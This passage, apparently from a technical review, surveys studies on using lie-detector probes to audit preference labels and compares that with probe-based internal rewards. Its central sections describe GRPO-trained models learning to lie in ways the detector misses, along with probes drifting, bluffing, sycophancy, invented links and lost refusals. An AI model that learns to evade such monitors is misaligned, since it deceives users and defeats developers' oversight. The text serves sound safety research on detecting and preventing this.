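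One simulated rater is cheap and tends to prefer lies, and the other is an expert who reviews any response that the detector flags. Each response gets a reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts these rewards into the probability that the label favours the lie.

| | Reward for the lie | Reward for the truth | Probability that the label favours the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the lie | 2 | 1 | 73% |
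| Detector flags the lie | −1 | 1 | 12% |

Cundy and Gleave give this probability as 5%, but it should be 12%. The gap between rewards of −1 and 1 is 2, and σ(−2) = 0.12. A probability of 5% would require a gap of about 3. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

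For on-policy training, Cundy and Gleave fitted a reward model to the labels and then used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt. They sampled eight responses per prompt. For off-policy training, they ran DPO on the same pairs. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive, and its judgements matched human ones 91% of the time.

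With GRPO, how often models lied depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate. One model trained with a 95% detector lied in 8% of its responses, and one trained with a 57% detector lied in 93%. Lying jumped once the true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. Below that threshold, GRPO models lied more than 85% of the time, mostly in ways the detector missed. An appendix puts the threshold nearer 60%, so its exact location is uncertain.

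With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. At a true positive rate of 82%, one DPO model lied in 15% of its responses. The original Llama model had lied in about 22%, often where the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie. DPO therefore left the model about as honest as before, or a little more so, even though the cheap rater rewarded it for undetected lies.

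### Why the average label doesn't predict the result

It would be natural to expect GRPO to produce lies only when most of the labels favour them. If t is the true positive rate, the share of labels that favour the lie is

$$0.73\,(1-t) + 0.12\,t$$

This is below one half whenever t is above about 0.38, or about 0.34 with the printed figure of 5%. At a true positive rate of 70%, only 30% of the labels favour the lie. A model that followed the average label would be honest, but GRPO models trained at around that rate lied most of the time.

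GRPO scores each response separately, so it can reinforce undetected lies even when lying gets a lower reward on average than telling the truth. Suppose the reward model has learned the rewards exactly and the model being trained writes six truthful responses, one lie that the detector would flag and one that it would miss. The rewards are 1 for each truthful response, −1 for the flagged lie and 2 for the missed one, with an average of 0.875. Each truthful response is 0.125 above the average and the undetected lie is 1.125 above it, so training reinforces that lie nine times as strongly as each truthful response. A model that learns to write only lies that the detector misses gets a higher reward than an honest one.

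A more sensitive detector leaves the reward model fewer examples to learn this from. Among the 58,500 training pairs, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% misses about 2,900 lies, while one with a rate of 57% misses about 25,000. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy labels. With it, GRPO needed a true positive rate of around 75% to produce honest models, compared with around 60% with the ordinary reward model, so more accurate reward models may need more sensitive detectors.

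However, the reward model's accuracy doesn't fully explain the sudden change. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the trained model's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. GRPO probably amplified the difference, because a type of response that scores slightly above average becomes more common, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

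DPO trains on only one pair of responses per prompt and can't try variations. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this makes it hard for DPO to learn which features separate missed lies from flagged ones, so it mostly learns how often the labels favour lies overall. At a true positive rate of 82%, 23% of the labels favour lies, which is not far from the 15% of responses in which the DPO model lied.

### Keeping the model close to an honest one

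GRPO also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty, which depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. The policy that best balances reward r against this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If an undetected lie earns 1 more than a truthful response, training under the penalty can multiply the odds of such a lie by e^(1/β). For a reference model that writes undetected lies 1% of the time and is otherwise truthful, those odds start at 1 to 99.

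| β | Undetected lies after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The exact values depend on the gap the reward model has learned, but the experiments followed this pattern. At a true positive rate of around 70%, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. When they lowered β below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. At a true positive rate of around 90%, β mattered much less, perhaps because the reward model's training data contained too few missed lies for it to learn to prefer them. With DPO at that rate, the model lied in fewer than 10% of its responses even when β was very low.

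This protection depends on an honest reference model, and it limits how much the trained model can learn from the rest of the reward. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties, so those developers may not accept a setting that worked here.

### Using fewer expert labels

Sending every flagged response to an expert is expensive. The detector flags 48,600 responses if there are 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Cundy and Gleave tested a variant called SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged response a reward of −1 without asking an expert.

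The variant needs expert labels only for the examples used to build the detector. In the first tests with GRPO, it produced mostly honest models at true positive rates of 80 to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. False positives are a plausible cause, because the variant also penalises truthful responses that the detector flags by mistake. If the detector flags the truthful response in a pair and misses the lie, the truthful response gets a reward of −1 and the lie gets 2, so the label favours the lie 95% of the time.

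Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this problem in their follow-up. When the detector's true positive rate was 90% or more, both methods produced undetected lies in roughly 10 to 20% of responses. The variant also did no worse than expert review when the detector was built from a different dataset and flagged up to about half of the truthful responses. The earlier increase in lying may have been partly noise, since a single model accounted for much of it and Cundy and Gleave call their results preliminary.

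Even with expert review, a detector can save a lot of work when lies are rare. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 responses are lies and the developer needs 300 lies to build a detector. Experts have to label about 3,000 random responses to find them. If the detector then catches 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%, it flags

$$120{,}000 \times (0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9) = 15{,}000$$

responses, for a total of 18,000 expert labels. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, the average lie then earns 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, well below the 1 that a truthful response earns. If the developer spent the same 18,000 labels on random checks, experts would catch only 15% of lies, and the average lie would earn 1.55. Random checks do have one advantage, which is that the model can't learn to avoid them.

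### Larger models and more realistic data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the penalty so that every model drifted about equally far from its reference model. When the detector's true positive rate was 99%, the share of undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

This is encouraging, but the larger models also lied less before training. Among the Llama and Qwen models in the study, the initial rate of lying was around 80% for the smallest and under 20% for the largest. At true positive rates of 80% or less, the larger reward models also preferred undetected lies more strongly. The larger reference models were more honest, which seems to have offset this preference. A developer who starts with a large but less honest model might not see the same improvement.

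Both studies use the same main dataset and simulated raters, and each training pair contains a truthful response and a lie. In most real preference pairs, both responses may be truthful, and raters choose between them for other reasons. Cundy and Gleave trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Hollinsworth and colleagues ran few experiments with their largest model. The lies in both studies also contradict facts in the prompt, so the experiments don't cover misconceptions that a rater holds and the model has also learned, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains.

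### DPO on pairs chosen by a probe

A second small study supports the view that DPO does little to teach a model to fool a detector. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Google's Gemma-3-1B, which had not had any safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A probe picked the least toxic reply as the chosen response and the most toxic as the rejected one, and Wehner and Fritz trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

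The probe supplied all the labels here instead of correcting a person's, but the dataset stayed fixed during training, as it would after a single audit. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz trained a second model on pairs chosen by a toxicity classifier that uses only the text, and a third on pairs chosen by the average of ten probes. They also held out some probes from choosing pairs, and fitted new ones after training. The last two columns give the AUROC of these probes on the trained model's activations.

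| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies after training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training on the probe-chosen pairs reduced toxicity nearly as much as training on the classifier's pairs, and the probes still detected the toxicity that remained. In the one-probe test, the probe that had chosen the pairs kept an AUROC of 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO may favor preserving the differences that the probe detects, because the model has to distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

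The result needs replication before anyone relies on that explanation. Each condition had a single training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so a difference of three or four percentage points could easily be chance. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, so a model trained to reduce it has less opportunity to hide the behavior than a model trained to avoid false claims that raters can't check.

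Wehner and Fritz also added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty while training the model on toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty lowered the final rate only slightly, to 35%. The probes used in training became a little less accurate than they were after ordinary training, but new probes detected toxicity about as well as before. DPO reduced toxicity much more, but the comparison is uneven because the probe penalty was meant to limit the harm of learning from toxic text.

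### The value of a held-out detector

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector that has no influence on the labels. If the first detector's flags become rarer but the second's don't, the model may have learned to evade the first. This comparison works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Two probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer will probably miss many of the same lies, so it seems safer to use different examples and a different method for the second detector, such as a judge that reads the text.

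A held-out probe can stay informative even when training makes a model much less honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to bluff on problems whose answers couldn't be derived. A probe fitted to the original model still separated these problems from solvable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in ten such runs. But its scores had drifted so that the unsolvable problems now averaged between 2 and 13, compared with 22 to 27 for the solvable ones, although a positive score was supposed to mean the answer could be derived. A developer who kept the original threshold would have missed most of the bluffing, even though the probe still ranked the problems well.

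Probes can also become less accurate without any pressure to evade them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model with a reward for writing code. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. In Wehner and Fritz's test, held-out probes did worst after training on the text classifier's pairs, which no probe had chosen. A drop in a held-out probe's accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove evasion.

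Developers who collect new labels after each round of training have another reason to refit their detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a detector from other models' responses and applied it to responses from the 8-billion-parameter model they were training. At high true positive rates, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses. Building it from the model's own responses generally kept false positives much lower. To refit the detector this way, the developer needs expert labels on some new responses in every round, which reduces the savings from the audit.

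Refitting doesn't guarantee that the detector will find what it missed before. Hollinsworth and colleagues also refitted their probe to the trained models' activations, and the measured rate of undetected lies hardly changed. Experts therefore need to check a random sample of the responses that no detector has flagged. If they find no false claims in a sample of 300, the rate among all unflagged responses is probably below 1%. That estimate doesn't depend on any detector, though it covers only the errors that the experts can recognise.

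## How much of the gain from internal rewards auditing captures

An audited dataset gives a model fewer chances to fool a probe than an internal reward does, but a developer also needs to know how much improvement the audit gives up. The captured share measures this. The developer trains one model on the raw labels, one on the audited labels and one with the internal reward, then measures the same outcome G in all three:

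$$C = \frac{G_{\text{audit}} - G_{\text{raw}}}{G_{\text{internal}} - G_{\text{raw}}}$$

In an invented example, 80% of answers contain no false claims after training on the raw labels, 86% after training on the audited labels, and 90% after training with the internal reward. The audit adds 6 points and the internal reward adds 10, so auditing captures 60% of the internal reward's gain.

If the developer checked 1,000 answers from each model, sampling error alone would give the captured share a 95% range of about 34% to 86%. The probe can't be used to measure the outcomes, because the third model may have learned to evade it. In that case, the probe might put the three figures at 80%, 87% and 98%, and the captured share would drop to 39% because evasion had inflated the third model's score. When an internal reward does harm, as in the Stanford project where accuracy on puzzles fell from 57%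 to 32%, any audit that helped would have a negative share. It makes sense to publish the three outcomes alongside the captured share.

No published study appears to have tested both auditing and internal rewards with the same probe, model and data. Xiao and Aranguri cut harmful responses by 63% and 78% by editing pairs, and Prasad and colleagues cut hallucinations by 58% with a system that included an internal reward. These figures describe different models and behaviours, so dividing one by another would be meaningless. Cundy and Gleave used one probe with both DPO and on-policy training, but only to audit labels.

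### One framework for data edits and reward changes

The nearest comparison is by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another study from Goodfire. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty and assumes that the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each concept:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(y)\Big)$$

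Here c_i(y) is a classifier's score for how strongly response y expresses concept i. Raters' choices might contain a large term for helpfulness and an accidental one for bold text. To stop the model from learning to overuse bold text, the developer has to cancel the bold-text term. The researchers compare four ways to do this.

| Intervention | What the developer changes | How it cancels the concept |
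|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The dataset | Removes the pairs, or the tokens within them, that express it |
| Reward shaping | The loss | Subtracts the concept's score from the reward |
| Activation steering | The activations during training | Adds the concept's direction, so the model needn't learn to produce it |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt during training | Asks for the concept, so the model links it to the request |

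Filtering whole pairs is a form of auditing, and reward shaping is the closest of the four to an internal reward. Applied to DPO, though, reward shaping scores only the responses already in the dataset. If m is DPO's implied score gap and s is the probe's score for the unwanted concept, the loss takes the form

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The λ term accounts for part of the rater's choice, leaving less for m to explain. If λ is 1, m is 0 and the chosen response scores 2 higher on the concept, the corrected loss gives the pair a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.5 under ordinary DPO. If the rejected response scores 2 higher instead, the weight is 0.88. As long as each response has a fixed probe score, the correction only changes how much each pair counts, which makes it closer to an audit that reweights pairs than to the on-policy reward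 Prasad and colleagues used on Gemma.

### Predicting what DPO will teach

Before training, Bhalla and colleagues look for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses. Their main dataset is Dolci, about 260,000 pairs that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its Olmo 3 models. They fit a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that hasn't had preference training. They then group features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters.

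The method then sorts the pairs into 512 topics according to which features are active in either response. It ignores which response was chosen at this stage, because otherwise it would build the topics from the difference it is meant to test.

For each pair and each feature cluster, they count the features that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in each response:

$$u = \frac{\text{features active in chosen} - \text{features active in rejected}}{\text{features in the cluster}}$$

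If a cluster has ten features, of which six are active in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, u is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The predicted effect is the average u within a topic minus the average u elsewhere. The subtraction removes general tendencies, such as chosen responses being longer and so activating more features of every kind. The researchers rank only effects that point the same way in both halves of the data.

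They trained the model with DPO and measured how its responses to Dolci prompts changed. Across feature clusters, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

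An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the prediction and the measurement both used sparse-autoencoder features, and the prompts came from the training dataset. Benchmarks give some independent support. The method indicated that parts of Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on standard tests of refusing them. But the method predicts what a model will learn from the labels, not whether the labels are wrong, and the same is true of the ranking from Xiao and Aranguri's probe.

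### Planted goblins and unwanted formatting

The researchers planted a known problem in the training data to test the four interventions. They rewrote 87,000 responses, about 5% of those in the supervised fine-tuning data, to include the word "goblin". They also added 13,680 preference pairs in which the chosen response mentioned goblins and the rejected one answered normally. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a set of standard benchmarks. The researchers planted four other traits in the same way, including formality and overconfidence.

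All four interventions cut the goblin mentions substantially. Filtering worked less well on the broader traits, because the researchers removed individual tokens and a trait such as formality is spread over the whole response. They chose not to drop whole pairs, because removing every planted pair would restore the original preference data. An audit that finds every planted error therefore succeeds almost by definition. The researchers also built the goblin detector from examples written for that purpose, so the goblin result doesn't show whether they could have removed a trait they hadn't already named.

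A test on formatting comes closer to measuring the share of the gain that auditing captures. DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, dashes and horizontal rules. The researchers targeted one of these at a time and counted all five by searching the model's text, not with a probe. They measured recovery, where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before it. They used the same four kinds of detector for token filtering and reward shaping: linear probes, attention probes, average differences in activations and sparse autoencoder features.

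Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. Neither was clearly better overall, and the choice of detector made a large difference to both. For a fault confined to a few visible tokens, editing the data therefore seems to recover about as much as changing the loss. This doesn't establish how much of the gain auditing captures, because the edit removed tokens instead of correcting labels. The researchers also dropped whole pairs in this test, but they chose them by text search, not with a probe.

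Most of the interventions also reduced formatting that they weren't aimed at. The linear probe for bold text had an AUROC of 0.96, but this was measured only on bold text versus neutral text. In training, the probe behaved like a detector for formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less, perhaps because several features together represent bold text and the intervention used only one. An audit could use a similar probe with a high AUROC and still flag many pairs for the wrong fault.

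### Repairing refusals

The safety tests are more informative because nobody planted the problem. They used four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, three trained on Dolci and the largest on a similar dataset, Tulu 3. DPO improved general benchmark scores but made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In many of the preference pairs that caused this, the user presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses.

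Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues explain that filtering can only stop a model from learning what the removed data teaches. Raising λ does more, because it gives pairs in which the chosen response refuses more weight than ordinary DPO does. If reward shaping gained twice what DPO had lost, a perfect filter, which could only prevent that loss, would have a captured share of 50%.

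An audit that reverses labels could exceed that limit, since each reversed pair becomes an example of a correct refusal. The study doesn't cover reversal, the treatment that gave Xiao and Aranguri their largest reduction.

The other two methods were harder to use. Inoculation prompting didn't consistently improve safety, so the researchers dropped it from these tests. Steering worked better on the rejected responses than on the chosen ones, where it made the trained model less responsive to the refusal direction, as if the model had learned to counteract the steering.

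Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarizes the research and advertises a product based on it, credits the improvement in both safety and performance to training on a "debugged" dataset. In the study itself, changing the loss produced the most consistent improvement.

### What the interventions only partly fixed

The researchers also chose four narrower faults that DPO had strengthened in the 8-billion-parameter model. When users asked for resources on a sensitive topic, the model added web links, almost all of them invented. It praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. It also wrote a crude genre of fan fiction and recognised which benchmark a question came from.

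The result reported for each fault comes from the intervention that worked best on it. All four faults became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and invented links were still more common than before DPO. Choosing the best of several interventions after seeing the results tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen.

One reason for the difficulty is that neither an audit nor a reweighted loss can do much about a fault that has few examples in the dataset. In the physics sycophancy case, the model was already fairly sycophantic before DPO, and Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside the physics pairs. Raising λ reduced general sycophancy only to about its pre-DPO level, and raising λ further lowered accuracy on other tasks without reducing sycophancy.

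The model's willingness to write fan fiction had a different cause. DPO still increased it somewhat after the researchers removed the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, from an earlier stage of training. Auditing preference labels can't correct what the model learned at that stage.

Goodfire expects that closing the rest of the gap for invented links will take either rewritten data or the internal reward that Prasad and colleagues developed. This is only a prediction, but it is telling that researchers who have worked on both methods expect filtering alone to be insufficient.

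### What an audit can't do

An audit can only change which of two existing responses is labelled as better. Suppose that 20% of responses are free of false claims and that the two responses in a pair are independent. Both responses contain a false claim in 64% of pairs, and neither does in 4%. A correct label can favour a truthful response over an untruthful one only in the remaining 32%. With an internal reward, the model could make eight attempts at each prompt, and at least one would be free of false claims 83% of the time.

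Each label also carries very little information, because it has only two possible values. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, learning exactly which ones adds at most

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.47$$

bits per pair. For a dataset the size of Dolci, a perfect audit would supply about 122,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. Goodfire's reward system scored nearly 12 million attempts in its hallucination experiment, most of them on a continuous scale. More scores don't guarantee better ones, since they all came from the same few probes and repeated those probes' mistakes. But a probe can also locate a fault within a response. When an answer makes 65 claims and one is false, a preference label can't point to it.

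An audit can't score new responses, so it can't directly discourage a kind of error that no response in the dataset contains. To do that, a developer would have to collect new pairs and audit those too.

*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a method that falls between the two approaches. It uses a frozen probe for reasoning that is written for show, and applies it to new responses as a filter. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and an outside check rewards the correct ones. If the probe's average score for an attempt reaches a threshold τ, the method sets that attempt's reward to zero and leaves it out of the update:

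$$\tilde r_k = \mathbf 1[\bar p_k < \tau]\,r_k, \qquad \hat A_k = \mathbf 1[\bar p_k < \tau]\,\frac{\tilde r_k - \text{mean}(\tilde r)}{\text{sd}(\tilde r) + \epsilon}$$

For example, four attempts might have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and probe scores of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the filtered rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Training reinforces the first and third attempts with a strength of 1, discourages the fourth with the same strength and ignores the second.

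As in an audit, the probe gives only a yes-or-no output, and the reward comes from another source. But the probe classifies new attempts throughout training, so the model can still learn to exploit the probe's mistakes.

### What an audit keeps

Auditing has these limits, but it gives a developer a list of changes that people can read before training starts. For each pair, the list can include the original label, the probe's score, what was done to the pair and who approved it. If a decision turns out to be wrong, the developer can restore the label and train again. With an internal reward, a developer could log every score, but nobody could approve 12 million of them in advance.

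The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) says Goodfire could trace the loss of refusals because Dolci's individual responses are public. Ai2's account relies on Goodfire's experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation, but any team that keeps its preference pairs can search for the source of a behavior in the same way.

The fan fiction pairs show why it helps to have a person decide whether a flagged label is wrong. In these stories, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen response writes the scene and the rejected one politely declines. Goodfire calls the pairs "very unwelcome", but someone else could reasonably prefer a silly, harmless story to a refusal, in which case the labels are correct. A probe for crude content would flag the pairs whether or not the labels are correct.

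This benefit depends on people actually reading the pairs. Reading the 30,000 swaps in the OLMo 2 experiment would take 500 hours at one minute each. Reviewing by topic is faster. The topics that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci had a median size of 401 pairs, so a reviewer could read a sample from each suspicious topic and make a single decision for the whole group. That decision would also apply to a few legitimate pairs, such as a satirical poem among abusive ones.

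### Review budgets

A developer who can review only a limited number of pairs should review those where errors are most common. The earlier dataset has 100,000 pairs, 10,000 of them with wrong labels. Suppose that people can review 6,000 pairs and recognise every mistake they see. Both detectors in the table have a true positive rate of 80%.

| How the developer picks the 6,000 pairs | Wrong labels found | Wrong labels left |
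|---|---|---|
| At random | 600 | 9,400 |
| At random from pairs flagged with a 10% false positive rate | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| At random from pairs flagged with a 2% false positive rate | 4,900 | 5,100 |

Even the weaker detector, which made the dataset worse when the developer reversed every label it flagged, makes reviewers nearly five times as productive.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested targeted review on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. They trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o instead of people, then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. Their method keeps the labels at the top of the ranking, reverses those at the very bottom without review, and sends the pairs just above the reversed ones to people for review.

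The method then trains a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, and repeats the process. It counts each human label several times so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh the human ones. To save more effort, the researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Human labels for 7% of TL;DR raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The human labels made the difference, since in a separate run on HH-RLHF without them, accuracy after five rounds was 75.7%, compared with 87.7% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also compared responses from models trained with DPO on each set of labels with those of the model before DPO.

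| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A ratio like the captured share can compare targeted review with full human labelling. On HH-RLHF, the gain from targeted review was 137% of the gain from labelling everything by hand (8.9 / 6.5), while the gain from random review was 51%. On TL;DR, the figure for targeted review is 310%, mainly because full human labelling improved the win rate by only one point, and a ratio with such a small denominator is nearly meaningless.

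Xu and colleagues suggest that RLTHF beat full human labelling because it left noisy labels out of the reward model's training data. But they treated the dataset's human labels as correct, so the accuracy figures measure how well a developer can reproduce raters' judgements at low cost, including their shared mistakes. An accuracy of 89.6% is surprisingly high for HH-RLHF, where human raters agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so the test pairs may have been cleaner than the public dataset. RLTHF also uses human labels to correct a model's labels, whereas an audit of rater errors starts with human labels, so its reviewers have to be more reliable than the original raters.

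### An experiment that could settle the question

To properly measure how much of the gain auditing captures, researchers would need questions with known answers and a probe fitted to separate facts before any preference training. They would use the same probe to audit the labels and to supply the internal reward. They would also need more than three models, because an internal reward usually comes with on-policy training, which could help or harm a model even without a probe.

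| Model | Labels | Training | What scores new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw | DPO | Nothing |
| 2 | Audited | DPO | Nothing |
| 3 | Raw | Robust DPO | Nothing |
| 4 | Raw | On-policy | Reward model |
| 5 | Audited | On-policy | Reward model |
| 6 | Raw | On-policy | Reward model and probe |

The fairest measure of the captured share is the gain from model 4 to model 5 divided by the gain from model 4 to model 6, because all three models have the same kind of training. Comparing models 1 and 2 measures the value of the audit when nothing scores new responses, which is the safer way to use the audit. The researchers should keep all the models about equally far from their reference model, since a larger gain could otherwise come from more training.

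The experiment would use two versions of the dataset, each with 10% of its labels wrong. The first would have labels reversed at random. In the second, one response in an eighth of the pairs would contain a persuasive falsehood, and simulated raters would prefer that response 80% of the time. Robust DPO should cope with the random errors but fail on the persuasive falsehoods. In the first version, all the gains may be too small to give a stable ratio. Both versions should also include some pairs in which both responses are false and some contested pairs, to measure how many legitimate preferences the audit removes.

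The experiment should also vary the probe's true positive rate, because a test with only an excellent probe could miss the jump in lying that Cundy and Gleave found with weaker ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, checking 10,000 answers per model instead of 1,000 would narrow the uncertainty from about ±26 points to about ±8. Each model would also need several training runs.

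After all the training, the researchers would run a held-out detector of the kind Cundy and Gleave recommend. They know the answers, so they could count the falsehoods without the detector, but they would use it to learn whether a developer without the answers would have noticed a problem.

If model 5 captured 80% of the gain on the persuasive falsehoods, and its remaining falsehoods were no harder to detect than before, a developer with similar data would have little reason to risk using an internal reward. If it captured only 20%, the internal reward would probably be worth using, even though it would require regular checks by experts and a second detector.
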